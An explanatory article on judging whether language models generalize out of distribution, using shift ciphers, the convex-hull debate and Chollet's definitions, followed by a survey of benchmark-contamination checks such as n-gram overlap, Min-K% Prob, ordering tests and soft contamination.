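# How to tell whether an AI system is going beyond its training distribution

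## What counts as going beyond the training distribution

Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a machine-learning system to perform well on inputs that differ from its training examples. Statisticians have long asked how far a fitted curve holds beyond its data points, and engineers have asked whether an image classifier still works when the camera changes. Such questions are much harder to answer for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because they learn from so much text that a problem that looks new to the person posing it may have hundreds of similar problems in the training data. A correct answer can then come from recall, from resemblance to familiar cases, or from working out something the data did not contain, and the answer looks the same in each case. The difference matters for predicting how a system will handle problems nobody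 has yet tried on it, and whether its safe behavior will carry over to them.

A simple cipher illustrates most of the difficulty. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", an example from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which tested language models on such ciphers. Anyone who understands the method can decode a shift of 12 as easily as one of 13. The two may be very different for a language model, because people on internet forums often use rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers, and hardly anyone uses rot-12.

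### How a model comes by its training distribution

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. In fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training software strengthens whatever led to high marks. Many of those tasks can be synthetic, meaning that a program writes them in bulk and checks the answers. A program could easily do this for ciphers, for example. The training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the examples from all these stages. An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from those examples in some stated respect, such as its content or the rule behind it.

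The definition should include how often something appeared in the training data, because knowing only whether it appeared isn't useful. For *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers added examples of a special task, at controlled frequencies, to the pretraining data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned the task even when it was rare, but the smaller ones did not, even though their data also contained examples of it.

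An input can also be out of distribution (OOD) for one training stage but not another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an input as OOD for a stage if it is improbable under that stage's distribution, for instance if its probability falls below a set threshold. A coding request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but be very unlike the fine-tuning data. If the model fails on it, the problem is in following instructions, so more knowledge of programming would not help.

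Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) point out in *Lexical Popularity* that most developers neither release their pretraining data nor document it properly, so outsiders can seldom tell which test items a model hasn't seen. For their own measurements they needed models whose makers had published everything, which limited them to small ones with 1 to 7 billion parameters. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy differed by up to 20% depending on how common the right answer's wording was in the training text, compared with the wrong answer's. When they replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which shouldn't change the results, the models lost between 16.25% and 27.5% of their accuracy on three of the tests.

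Even full access to the training data is not always enough to tell whether an input is new, because a large corpus contains a little of almost everything. To get a clear case, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written stories expected to contain no spelling mistakes, then put typos into the test stories. Typos were new to that model, but almost nothing so simple would be new to a commercial chatbot.

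### Why geometry does not settle it

Mathematics seems to offer a cleaner definition. Each training example can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for each pixel or feature. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a new point falls inside the hull and extrapolates when it falls outside.

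*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that in high-dimensional data, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training set. A rough calculation shows why. A new point can lie inside the hull only if each of its coordinates is within the range of the training values for that coordinate. If the new point comes from the same source as the N training points, the chance that a given coordinate is within range is (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 99.8% for 1,000 training points. With 1,000 independent coordinates, the chance that all of them are within range is 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. Most points that pass this check are still outside the hull, because the hull fills only part of the box defined by those ranges.

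The exact condition is harsher. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by which a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. The theorem holds in the limit of large d, so the figures below are only rough sizes:

| Dimensions | Training points needed |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 51 |
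| 50 | about 671,000 |
| 100 | about 11 trillion |

An image in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 150,528 dimensions. Replacing raw pixels with the features a trained network computes still left most test images outside the hull of the training images. With just 30 of the 512 features, 14% of test images of handwritten digits lay inside the hull, and 1% of ImageNet's. These were ordinary test images from the same source as the training images, and networks classify such images well. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the same point, based on the fact that a high-dimensional body has nearly all its volume close to its surface. If falling outside the hull counts as extrapolation, almost every new input is an extrapolation, and the term doesn't help distinguish unusual inputs from ordinary ones.

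Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the high dimension is only apparent. Reducing the activity in a classifier's last layer to eight numbers, or even four, hardly hurt its accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images did fall inside the hull. But a network's accuracy was related to how close the test images were to training examples, with no clear relation to whether they fell inside the hull. Neither side of the dispute, then, defended the hull as a measure of generalization, and closeness was the better idea, at least for small image classifiers.

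For language, closeness to the training data doesn't settle whether a task is beyond the training distribution, because whether two tasks are close depends on how one compares them. The rot-12 and rot-13 versions of a sentence differ in every letter, but they are close to someone who knows that one shifts each letter 12 places through the alphabet and the other shifts it 13.

### New in what respect

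Researchers have sorted these respects in several ways. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers and distinguishes six types of generalization, including generalization to new combinations of known parts, new tasks, new languages and new subject areas. Success in one respect is weak evidence of success in another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned older open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After training on one dataset, the same model scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing gives 50%. They then removed the part of each score that performance on the original dataset would predict. The remainders for two out-of-distribution datasets could rise together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. The claim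 that a model "generalizes out of distribution" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it specifies how the new data differ from the training data.

Five kinds of novelty cover most of the tests that evaluators use on today's systems, and each requires more than the one before.

| What is new | Cipher task | The least that would solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A rot-13 spoiler whose solution is also online | Retrieval |
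| Content | A rot-13 message that nobody has written before | Interpolation |
| Length or difficulty | The same, but 5,000 letters long | Interpolation, with very few slips |
| Combination of skills | A rot-13 message whose plain text is in Pig Latin | Recombination |
| Underlying rule | A few words and their encodings, with the rule left unstated | Rule induction |
| Concept | A scrambled alphabet, for a solver who has never heard of counting letters | Invention of a concept |

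Retrieval means reproducing an answer, or a close copy of one, that was in the training data. From here on, interpolation means answering a new case by blending nearby training cases of the same kind, not falling inside the convex hull of the training data. For example, a model trained on thousands of decoded rot-13 messages can decode another this way without using a general rule. Recombination means joining skills that the model learned separately in training.

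Rule induction is working out an unfamiliar rule from evidence given at test time and applying it. Suppose the solver sees that "cat" becomes "dcu" and "stone" becomes "tvrog". Each letter moves forward in the alphabet, by 1 place for the first letter, 2 for the next and so on, and the shift returns to 1 after every vowel. Without that reset, the rule would make a poor test because the solver may already know it. Johannes Trithemius described that simpler cipher in the early 1500s, and many web pages explain it.

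Inventing a concept is rarer still. Al-Kindi, a scholar in ninth-century Baghdad, left the earliest known account of breaking a cipher by counting how often each letter occurs. Before someone had that idea, no set of worked examples, however large, would have contained it. Every model today has been trained on descriptions of it, which is why this kind of novelty is hard to test for.

These processes have no sharp boundaries. If a developer trains a model on a million made-up ciphers, each with its own rule, the vowel cipher is another problem of a familiar type, and a model that appears to induce its rule may be interpolating between rules from training.

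### New to the system or new to its makers

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of generalization. System-centric generalization is the ability to handle situations the system itself has not met. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. A model that solves the vowel cipher after practicing on a million similar ones shows system-centric generalization, but it succeeds partly because people guessed what sort of puzzle was coming.

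Chollet objected that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data, and that the system's score doesn't show how much they relied on either. His example is a lookup table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and answers a new situation with the response to the nearest stored one. The table generalizes only slightly and never gets better at it. Yet with a dense enough sample, it can master any task for which someone can generate unlimited data, which he says includes every video game. He called this local generalization. He defined two higher levels, broad generalization, which covers a whole field of activity such as household chores, and extreme generalization, which extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything seen before.

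This complaint led Chollet to define intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks lie from that experience. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they could not have known in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. To make these quantities exact, Chollet used algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, and a relative version, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one string when given another. Changing one number turns a rot-13 decoder into a rot-12 decoder, so that step is tiny, while the vowel rule is a larger step because it needs extra lines of code. Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so the formula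 is more useful for designing tests than for taking measurements. The benchmark he built on it, ARC, became the best-known test of this kind.

Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, and Chollet himself did not present it as the only true one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. This disagreement hardly matters for telling whether a system is inferring a rule or interpolating between many training examples. Either way, an evaluator has to ask what the developers prepared the system for, and they can prepare it for a great deal by using synthetic tasks in reinforcement learning.

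### Comparing items that differ only in novelty

A score of 90% on rot-13 messages is equally consistent with interpolation and with a full grasp of the rule. A low score on new problems is also ambiguous, because new problems are often harder. To resolve this ambiguity, evaluators can compare scores on items that are equally difficult but differ in novelty, and base their conclusions mainly on the difference.

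Shift ciphers are unusually well suited to testing whether a model applies a rule or recalls common cases. A solver can move letters backward by n places or forward by 26 − n, so the work per letter grows up to a shift of 13 and then shrinks again. That makes rot-13 the hardest shift, and it is also by far the most common one online. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, worked out how accuracy would vary by shift under different ways of solving the cipher. Applying the rule flawlessly would give 100% accuracy at every shift. Applying it with occasional slips would make accuracy fall toward the middle shifts. Recalling common cases would produce a spike in accuracy at 13.

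In one experiment, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded seven-letter words letter by letter, after each word had been encoded by shifting its letters between 1 and 25 places along the alphabet. Accuracy fell toward the middle of that range, except for a spike at 13. It also rose from 26% to 70% as the hidden words went from nonsense strings to common words. Yet the same model was nearly perfect on an equivalent puzzle that used numbers instead of letters. It seems to have been able to carry out the procedure, but to have combined it with memory and a bias toward likely words. A model's answer may therefore come from more than one process.

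High scores can hide the gap between common and rare versions of a task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated such tests with o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did as well with rot-12 as with rot-13 on the easiest messages, but it again did better with rot-13 when the hidden text was less probable. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% with the words' first letters and 99.9% with their second letters, but used far more tokens on the second-letter version. Equal scores near the top of the scale are therefore weak evidence that a model handles both versions equally well, and token counts can reveal a difference that accuracy doesn't. Both sets of results are out of date as measurements of what models can do, but the method is less dated.

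In messier domains, the matching is never perfect. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compares models' moves in well-known openings, positions from random play, and boards with randomly scattered pieces. Pleiss and colleagues concede that good moves may be harder to find on a scattered board, so they put more trust in the rate of illegal moves, since the rules are the same on every board. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash at its lowest reasoning setting made illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings and 51.6% of the scattered positions. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking off, the rates were 2.2% and 72.0%. The Claude figures need some care because 14.4% of its answers were not well-formed moves and were counted as illegal, but the overall pattern also held in a second notation. At moderate reasoning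 effort, GPT-5's average loss per move fell by 72%, while the relative gap between familiar and scattered positions widened. The illegal-move rates therefore describe models answering with little or no reasoning, and newer models have since replaced them.

In a stronger design, a model that relies on learned associations instead of the rule gets the wrong answer. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on tasks in which particular symbols tended to play particular roles, then reversed those roles in the test. Models trained with a small vocabulary failed if the association had always held in training. Models trained with a larger vocabulary passed regardless of how strong the association had been, so variety in the data seems to have helped them learn the rule.

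Tools complicate all of these comparisons. A model allowed to run code can write a short loop that decodes every shift equally well. Wang and colleagues argue that systems that look things up and use tools can handle inputs that no feasible adjustment of the model's parameters would cover. An evaluator has to state whether they are testing the model alone or the model with its tools, because a task that is new to the model alone can be routine for the model with tools.

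### Whether the process matters if the result is the same

One objection to the whole enterprise is that a system that does expert work by interpolating over most of what people have ever written brings the same benefit to its users, and the same harm to victims of its misuse, as one that reasons from first principles. Chollet's lookup table supports this objection, because a table with enough coverage can reach any level of skill on a task. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* also explains that memorization and generalization can coexist. A model that stores the penguin as an exception keeps its general rule that birds fly, and controlled studies have found that language models learn reusable procedures while also memorizing parts of their data.

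The objection seems right about what a system can do today. If a system already performs a dangerous task, a finding of "mere interpolation" should reassure nobody. The objection is weaker when applied to what the system might do next. A skill that depends on training data covering the task should fail where that coverage ends and improve as developers add data, so a new ability would normally follow a decision to train for it. But a system that infers general rules from its data can gain skills in a field nobody prepared it for. Developers could check their own records to see which is happening, while outsiders rarely see the data and have to infer it from tests.

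## Checking whether the model has already seen the test

Contamination is the presence of test items, or their equivalents, in a model's training data. Evaluators check for it first because a model may simply retrieve the right answer to a question from its training data. Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, leak easily because their files are in public repositories and people copy the questions into blog posts, lecture notes and other datasets. The checks an evaluator can run depend on how much access the developer gives, which ranges from the whole training corpus to only a chat window.

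| Check | Access it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram overlap | The training data | Reworded or translated copies |
| Canary string | The training data, or a model to prompt | Copies of the questions without the string |
| Min-K% Prob | The probability of each token in a chosen text | Much of what the model saw only once or twice |
| Masked answer options | Ordinary text replies | Questions the model learned from but cannot recite |
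| Partial prompts | A model that continues raw text | Exposure that later training has covered up |
| Ordering test | The probability of long texts | Single, shuffled or reworded copies |

### Searching for copies

A developer can check for overlap by searching the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) from each test item, then deleting or reporting the matches. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3, and Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Short runs produce false matches because unrelated texts share stock phrases, while long runs can miss copies with a few words changed.

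Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found no value of n that works well for detecting n-token overlap. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token training passages whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and retrained the model from scratch. It still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. After a much harsher filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, it still completed about 1%. These completions were not creative, because for every such passage they looked up, the original data held near-copies that the overlap search had not matched. The passages the model still completed after the harsher filter were mostly predictable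 patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

The same team showed how a developer could cheat. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen, made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, and fine-tuned models on those. In one method they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, so that no long run of the original remained. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original verbatim. An overlap search can therefore fail to detect that a model has in effect seen the test, and a model that reproduces a passage may have learned it only from near-copies.

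Few developers let outsiders search their training data, so evaluators sometimes search the web instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained a good part of the question and the right answer. That makes those questions available for training but doesn't show that any developer used them.

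A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in each of its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and drop any file that contains it, and outsiders can ask a model to recite it. A model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on something containing the code, though possibly only a page that discusses it. The bigger weakness is that someone who copies a few questions into a forum post has no reason to copy the code.

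### Reading exposure from token probabilities

Users of some models can see the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Training on a text raises those probabilities, so an evaluator can look for texts whose tokens have suspiciously high probabilities. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith et al., 2023) introduced the best-known test of this kind, Min-K% Prob. It uses only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a text the model wasn't trained on nearly always contains a few words with low probability.

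The score is the average log-probability of the least likely k% of tokens, and Shi and colleagues set k to 20. Suppose a question has ten tokens, and the two least likely have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. The score is (ln 0.02 + ln 0.05)/2, or about −3.45. If training on the question had raised the two lowest probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the score would be about −1.41. The evaluator flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold.

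Shi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob to try to separate old Wikipedia pages, which the models had presumably seen, from pages about events in 2023, which they could not have seen. On average, a seen page outscored an unseen one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also found that detection gets harder as the training data grow and as an item appears in them less often, which makes leading models harder to test. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (September 2026) reports only 56% to 62% for Min-K% Prob on five older open models, depending on the length of the text, and 53% to 58% on paraphrases.

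Even those figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because old and new pages differ in topics and vocabulary, so a test can partly separate them by date. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites several studies in which such tests did little better than guessing once researchers removed these differences. The test also tends to flag unseen text made of common words, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), and many benchmark questions use plain language.

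### Asking the model to fill in what is missing

An evaluator who can see only a model's text replies can hide part of a question and ask the model to supply it. In one version, the evaluator hides a wrong answer option, shows the question and the other options, says which one is correct, and asks for the exact text of the missing option. Knowing the subject helps little, because a question writer could have chosen many wrong answers and worded each in many ways.

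In March 2026, Reddy M and Karmakar tested whether six older models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, could reproduce a hidden option from a multiple-choice question. The models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time on average, ranging from 0% to 21.4%. Some of that may be recall, though anyone can guess the missing option when the others are 10, 20 and 30. They flagged a much larger share of questions, 72.5%, because they also counted replies that matched half of the option's tokens and replies that restored a word hidden in the question itself. A fluent reader can often restore such a word without having seen the question. They also compared the results with random guessing rather than with results on new questions, so the 72.5% is weak evidence of memorization.

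DeepSeek-R1's results look like a measurement fault. The model never reproduced an option or a word exactly, and it scored 29% on a sample of ordinary MMLU questions, where guessing would give 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a special kind of distributed memorization, but a simpler explanation is that their software misread the model's replies.

Partial-prompt tests work on any kind of question. The evaluator gives the model the first part of a problem as raw text and checks whether it continues with the rest. Earlier work that Anand cites found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when given the first 60% of each, but almost none of the problems published after its training.

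In November 2026 Anand measured how often such tests go wrong, using seven small open models. As a control he used 60 recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, 30 of which were newer than every model. When the models saw 40% or 60% of a problem, none of them completed the rest exactly. When they saw 80%, they completed the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases overall and in 6.2% of cases on the 30 newest problems. This happens because AIME problems often end with a phrase like "Find m+n," and an 80% prompt may leave nothing else to complete.

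Looser scoring makes this worse. Many evaluators count a near match as a sign of memorization, but on MATH-500 the rate of near matches depended heavily on how much of the problem was left to complete. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the test flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words remaining and 5.5% of those with at least 25. Anand tries to correct for this by comparing models from different families on the same problem and counting a flag only when models from the other families do badly. That cut the flags for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 22.6% to 11.4% of MATH-500 and left models from other families with at most 1.6%, so something specific to Qwen2.5 does seem to remain.

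The test also misses exposure. Two DeepSeek models were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math models, including the one that could recite over half the benchmark, yet they recalled almost no more of it than models from other families did. They may have kept the benefit of the exposure and lost the ability to recite. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, so Anand could also examine the test's flags for its Olmo 3 model, searching the data of the model's predecessor as a stand-in. The test flagged 1 of the 28 problems with a passage in the ordinary web text, and 16 of the 163 problems with no passage in either corpus he searched. For Olmo 3, at least, the flags seem to reflect how predictable a problem's ending is.

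### Testing the order of the questions

The one check with a statistical guarantee against false alarms uses the order of the questions rather than the individual questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that most benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, but one trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

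Suppose an evaluator joins all the questions in their published order, gets the model's log-probability for the whole text, and repeats this for 99 random shuffles. If the model never saw the file, the published order is just one of 100 orders with an equal chance of coming out on top. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme without contamination, is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1),

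where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number that the model finds more probable than the published order. If the published order beats all 99 shuffles, then b = 0 and p = 1/100. If four shuffles beat it, p = 5/100.

With m shuffles, this version cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take billions of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the questions into groups, 50 in most of their experiments. Within each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. They then test whether the mean difference across groups is above zero. A small positive difference that is consistent across the groups is enough to produce a tiny p-value.

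Oren and colleagues tested the method's sensitivity by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on data in which they had planted ten test sets. The method detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 in 100 billion or less, and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, it began to detect some test sets at two copies and became fairly reliable at around four. When they audited four public models of the time on eight benchmarks, they found little sign of contamination. The strongest evidence, for Mistral-7B on a science test, had a p-value of 0.001, which they treated with caution because they had run so many tests.

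The guarantee covers only a preference for the published order of the questions. A model can prefer that order without having seen it if the benchmark's makers sorted the questions by difficulty or numbered them. The test can miss questions that reached the training data one at a time, in shuffled files or reworded, because the model had no published order to learn. The test also needs log-probabilities for long texts, which many commercial services don't provide.

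### Learning from a test without memorizing it

Most of these detectors look for memorization and treat it as a sign of exposure. But a model can learn from test questions without being able to recite them, which leaves little to detect. One method with this problem is CDD, in which the evaluator asks a model the same question many times, with some randomness, and measures how similar the answers are, on the assumption that a model will keep giving an answer it has memorized.

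In *No Memorization, No Detection* (March 2026), Sela tested CDD on models he had deliberately contaminated by fine-tuning them on known benchmark questions, with up to ten copies of each. The models had 70 to 410 million parameters. When he made three passes through the data with a common low-compute method, which trains under 0.2% as many parameters as the model has, CDD was right about 50% of the time, which is chance. Min-K% Prob still reached 77% accuracy on grade-school math problems in the largest model when it had seen ten copies of each question. When he trained all of that model's parameters, CDD reached 96% accuracy, because the model now recited its answers. These models are tiny, and CDD's inventors had reported success on models with 7 billion parameters, so Sela's result shows that CDD can fail but not how often it fails on large models.

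There are more ways to hide a test's presence in the training data of today's reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that a short round of reinforcement learning weakened the traces of earlier contamination. They also found that ten detectors mostly did no better than guessing when the contamination came at the end of training and included worked reasoning.

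What a model learns from seeing test questions depends on the model and its training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) put whole copies of a competition-math test into the pretraining data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Scores jumped at around 100 copies but fell to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, which suggests the models were retrieving memorized answers. But models this small couldn't solve the problems without having seen them, and a more capable model might learn the method along with the answer.

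### Soft contamination

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define a semantic duplicate as a training item that differs in wording from a test item but shares its core idea, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, is to turn a list of lists into a single list. The training data contained another function that did the same job with different variable names and a different method, so an ordinary overlap search would not connect the two.

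Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. A separate model turned each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test item, they took up to 100 candidates per dataset from the most similar 0.1% of the training items and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests.

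Counting every problem with at least one apparent duplicate magnifies the judge's false positives. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of non-duplicates, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 63% of clean problems after checking 100 candidates for each. On pairs that people had labeled, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, so the researchers had a stronger model recheck the pairs it flagged. The MBPP result is safe because about 40% of the close matches they sampled were marked as duplicates, far too many to be mistakes. Duplicates are also expected there, since MBPP consists of exercises that programmers write all the time. The CodeForces figure depends more on the stronger model's recheck. Missed duplicates may offset some of the false positives, since the judge missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a subset of the other, and the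 researchers didn't search 99% of the pretraining data.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the filters that developers use, or their best reproductions of them, on the duplicates they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
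| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo's developers had already filtered some of this data, which would have removed many of the easy cases, so the filters may do better on raw text. But they work by matching shared strings, and semantic duplicates mostly don't share any. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

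To measure how much duplicates help, the researchers divided a benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. The clearest results came from MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the one without duplicates in the training data. Exact copies worked about as well as new stories built on the same logic, while texts that were only similar in topic hardly helped. Olmo 3 may partly have learned a good way of approaching such stories, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used for training, and gains were larger when a better model wrote them.

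The effect varied across benchmarks. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy on the other half from 46.4% to 53.6%. On ZebraLogic they didn't help, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy from 36.9% to about 28%.

A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. Since 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to MBPP were duplicates, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They applied this rate to MuSR by adding four duplicates of each of 125 stories to a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models beat clean ones on the other 125 stories by 11.4 percentage points for Olmo-3-7B, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

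Calling the rate "realistic" needs some qualification, because it comes from MBPP, whose tasks are unusually common, while the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. Because they duplicated 125 stories at once, 5% of the fine-tuning examples were MuSR-style mysteries. Part of Olmo's gain over the clean model came from the clean model's score dropping from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The two Qwen models give better support, since their clean versions improved with training and the contaminated ones still scored higher.

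Spiesberger and colleagues call the result shallow generalization, meaning a gain that reaches unseen items of one benchmark but not related benchmarks. For MuSR, the gain on unseen items is well supported. The claim that gains don't reach related benchmarks is weaker because of the benchmarks they used for comparison. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing gives about 24%. Scores on a test that hard might not improve even if the model had become better at mysteries, and the contaminated Qwen3 did improve on it modestly. For ZebraLogic they used a science test, which has little to do with logic puzzles. The best-matched comparison was between MBPP and HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks, and there the gain did transfer, with accuracy on HumanEval rising from 55.3% to 67.0%. The researchers acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

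It is still unclear how shallow the gains are. But the experiments undermine the common safeguard of keeping some of a benchmark's questions out of the training data and treating the score on them as a measure of generalization. If the training data contain enough problems of the same kind, interpolation can raise that score too.

### Tracing answers to the training data

With an open-data model, an evaluator can also trace an answer back to texts it may have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute that finds every stretch of a reply that appears word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, in about 4.5 seconds. It can do this because its makers sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. The tool looks up the text starting at each word of the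 reply in turn. Each lookup lands between two neighboring entries, and one of those two shares the longest match. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents they come from.

In one case, an Olmo model solved an AIME problem that required the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. The line that calculated this as 210 appeared verbatim in the post-training data. Such a match doesn't mean the model copied the solution, since a standard calculation can appear in thousands of places. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against assuming that a matching document caused the output. A lack of matches is not conclusive either. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in code is enough to stop the tool from ranking the true source first when the passage is longer than about 15 tokens.

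Word-for-word matching suits long outputs, but many answers are only a word or two long. For short answers, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (*Generalization v.s. Memorization*, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) measured how closely the probabilities a model assigns follow the frequencies in its training data. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the answers. For each pair, they divided the number of times both phrases appeared in the same document by the number of times the question phrase appeared at all. If a phrase about the Eiffel Tower occurs 1,000 times, and "Paris" is in the same document in 400 of those cases, the value is 0.4. They then ranked the pairs by this value and by the probability the model gave to the answer phrase, and called the correlation between the two rankings distributional memorization.

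Wang, Antoniades and colleagues applied it to the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were already old. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and increased with model size. On MMLU, it was weaker and decreased with model size. On translation and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that models rely on memorization for facts and on generalization for reasoning.

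The part of that conclusion about factual questions is convincing. It is supported by an experiment in which one Olmo model answered 29% of the trivia questions correctly when the instructions were reworded to resemble the training data, and 10% when they were made as unlike the data as possible. The part about reasoning is doubtful because the Pythia models solved under 5% of the GSM8K problems, so a missing correlation is little evidence of how a model reasons when it succeeds. A low correlation with phrase counts is also consistent with interpolation between problems that share a method but few phrases, as semantic duplicates do.

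### What an outsider can conclude about a closed model

Outsiders can't run the search-based checks on a closed model, and usually can't run the ones that need full token probabilities. They have only the model's text replies and whatever the developer chooses to report. Sometimes these are enough to show that the model has seen the test. If a model recites a long and unpredictable passage from a benchmark, and models from other companies cannot, it was very probably trained on that passage or on close copies.

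A model that cannot recite a benchmark may still have trained on it. It may have seen the benchmark only a few times, or seen it before a round of reinforcement learning, or practiced on thousands of semantic duplicates. Practice on duplicates is the most likely of these for a leading model, since developers now generate training problems in bulk, often by rewording existing ones. No detector described here can find semantic duplicates from a model's text replies alone. Spiesberger and colleagues expect closed corpora to contain more of them than Olmo's does, which is plausible but untested.

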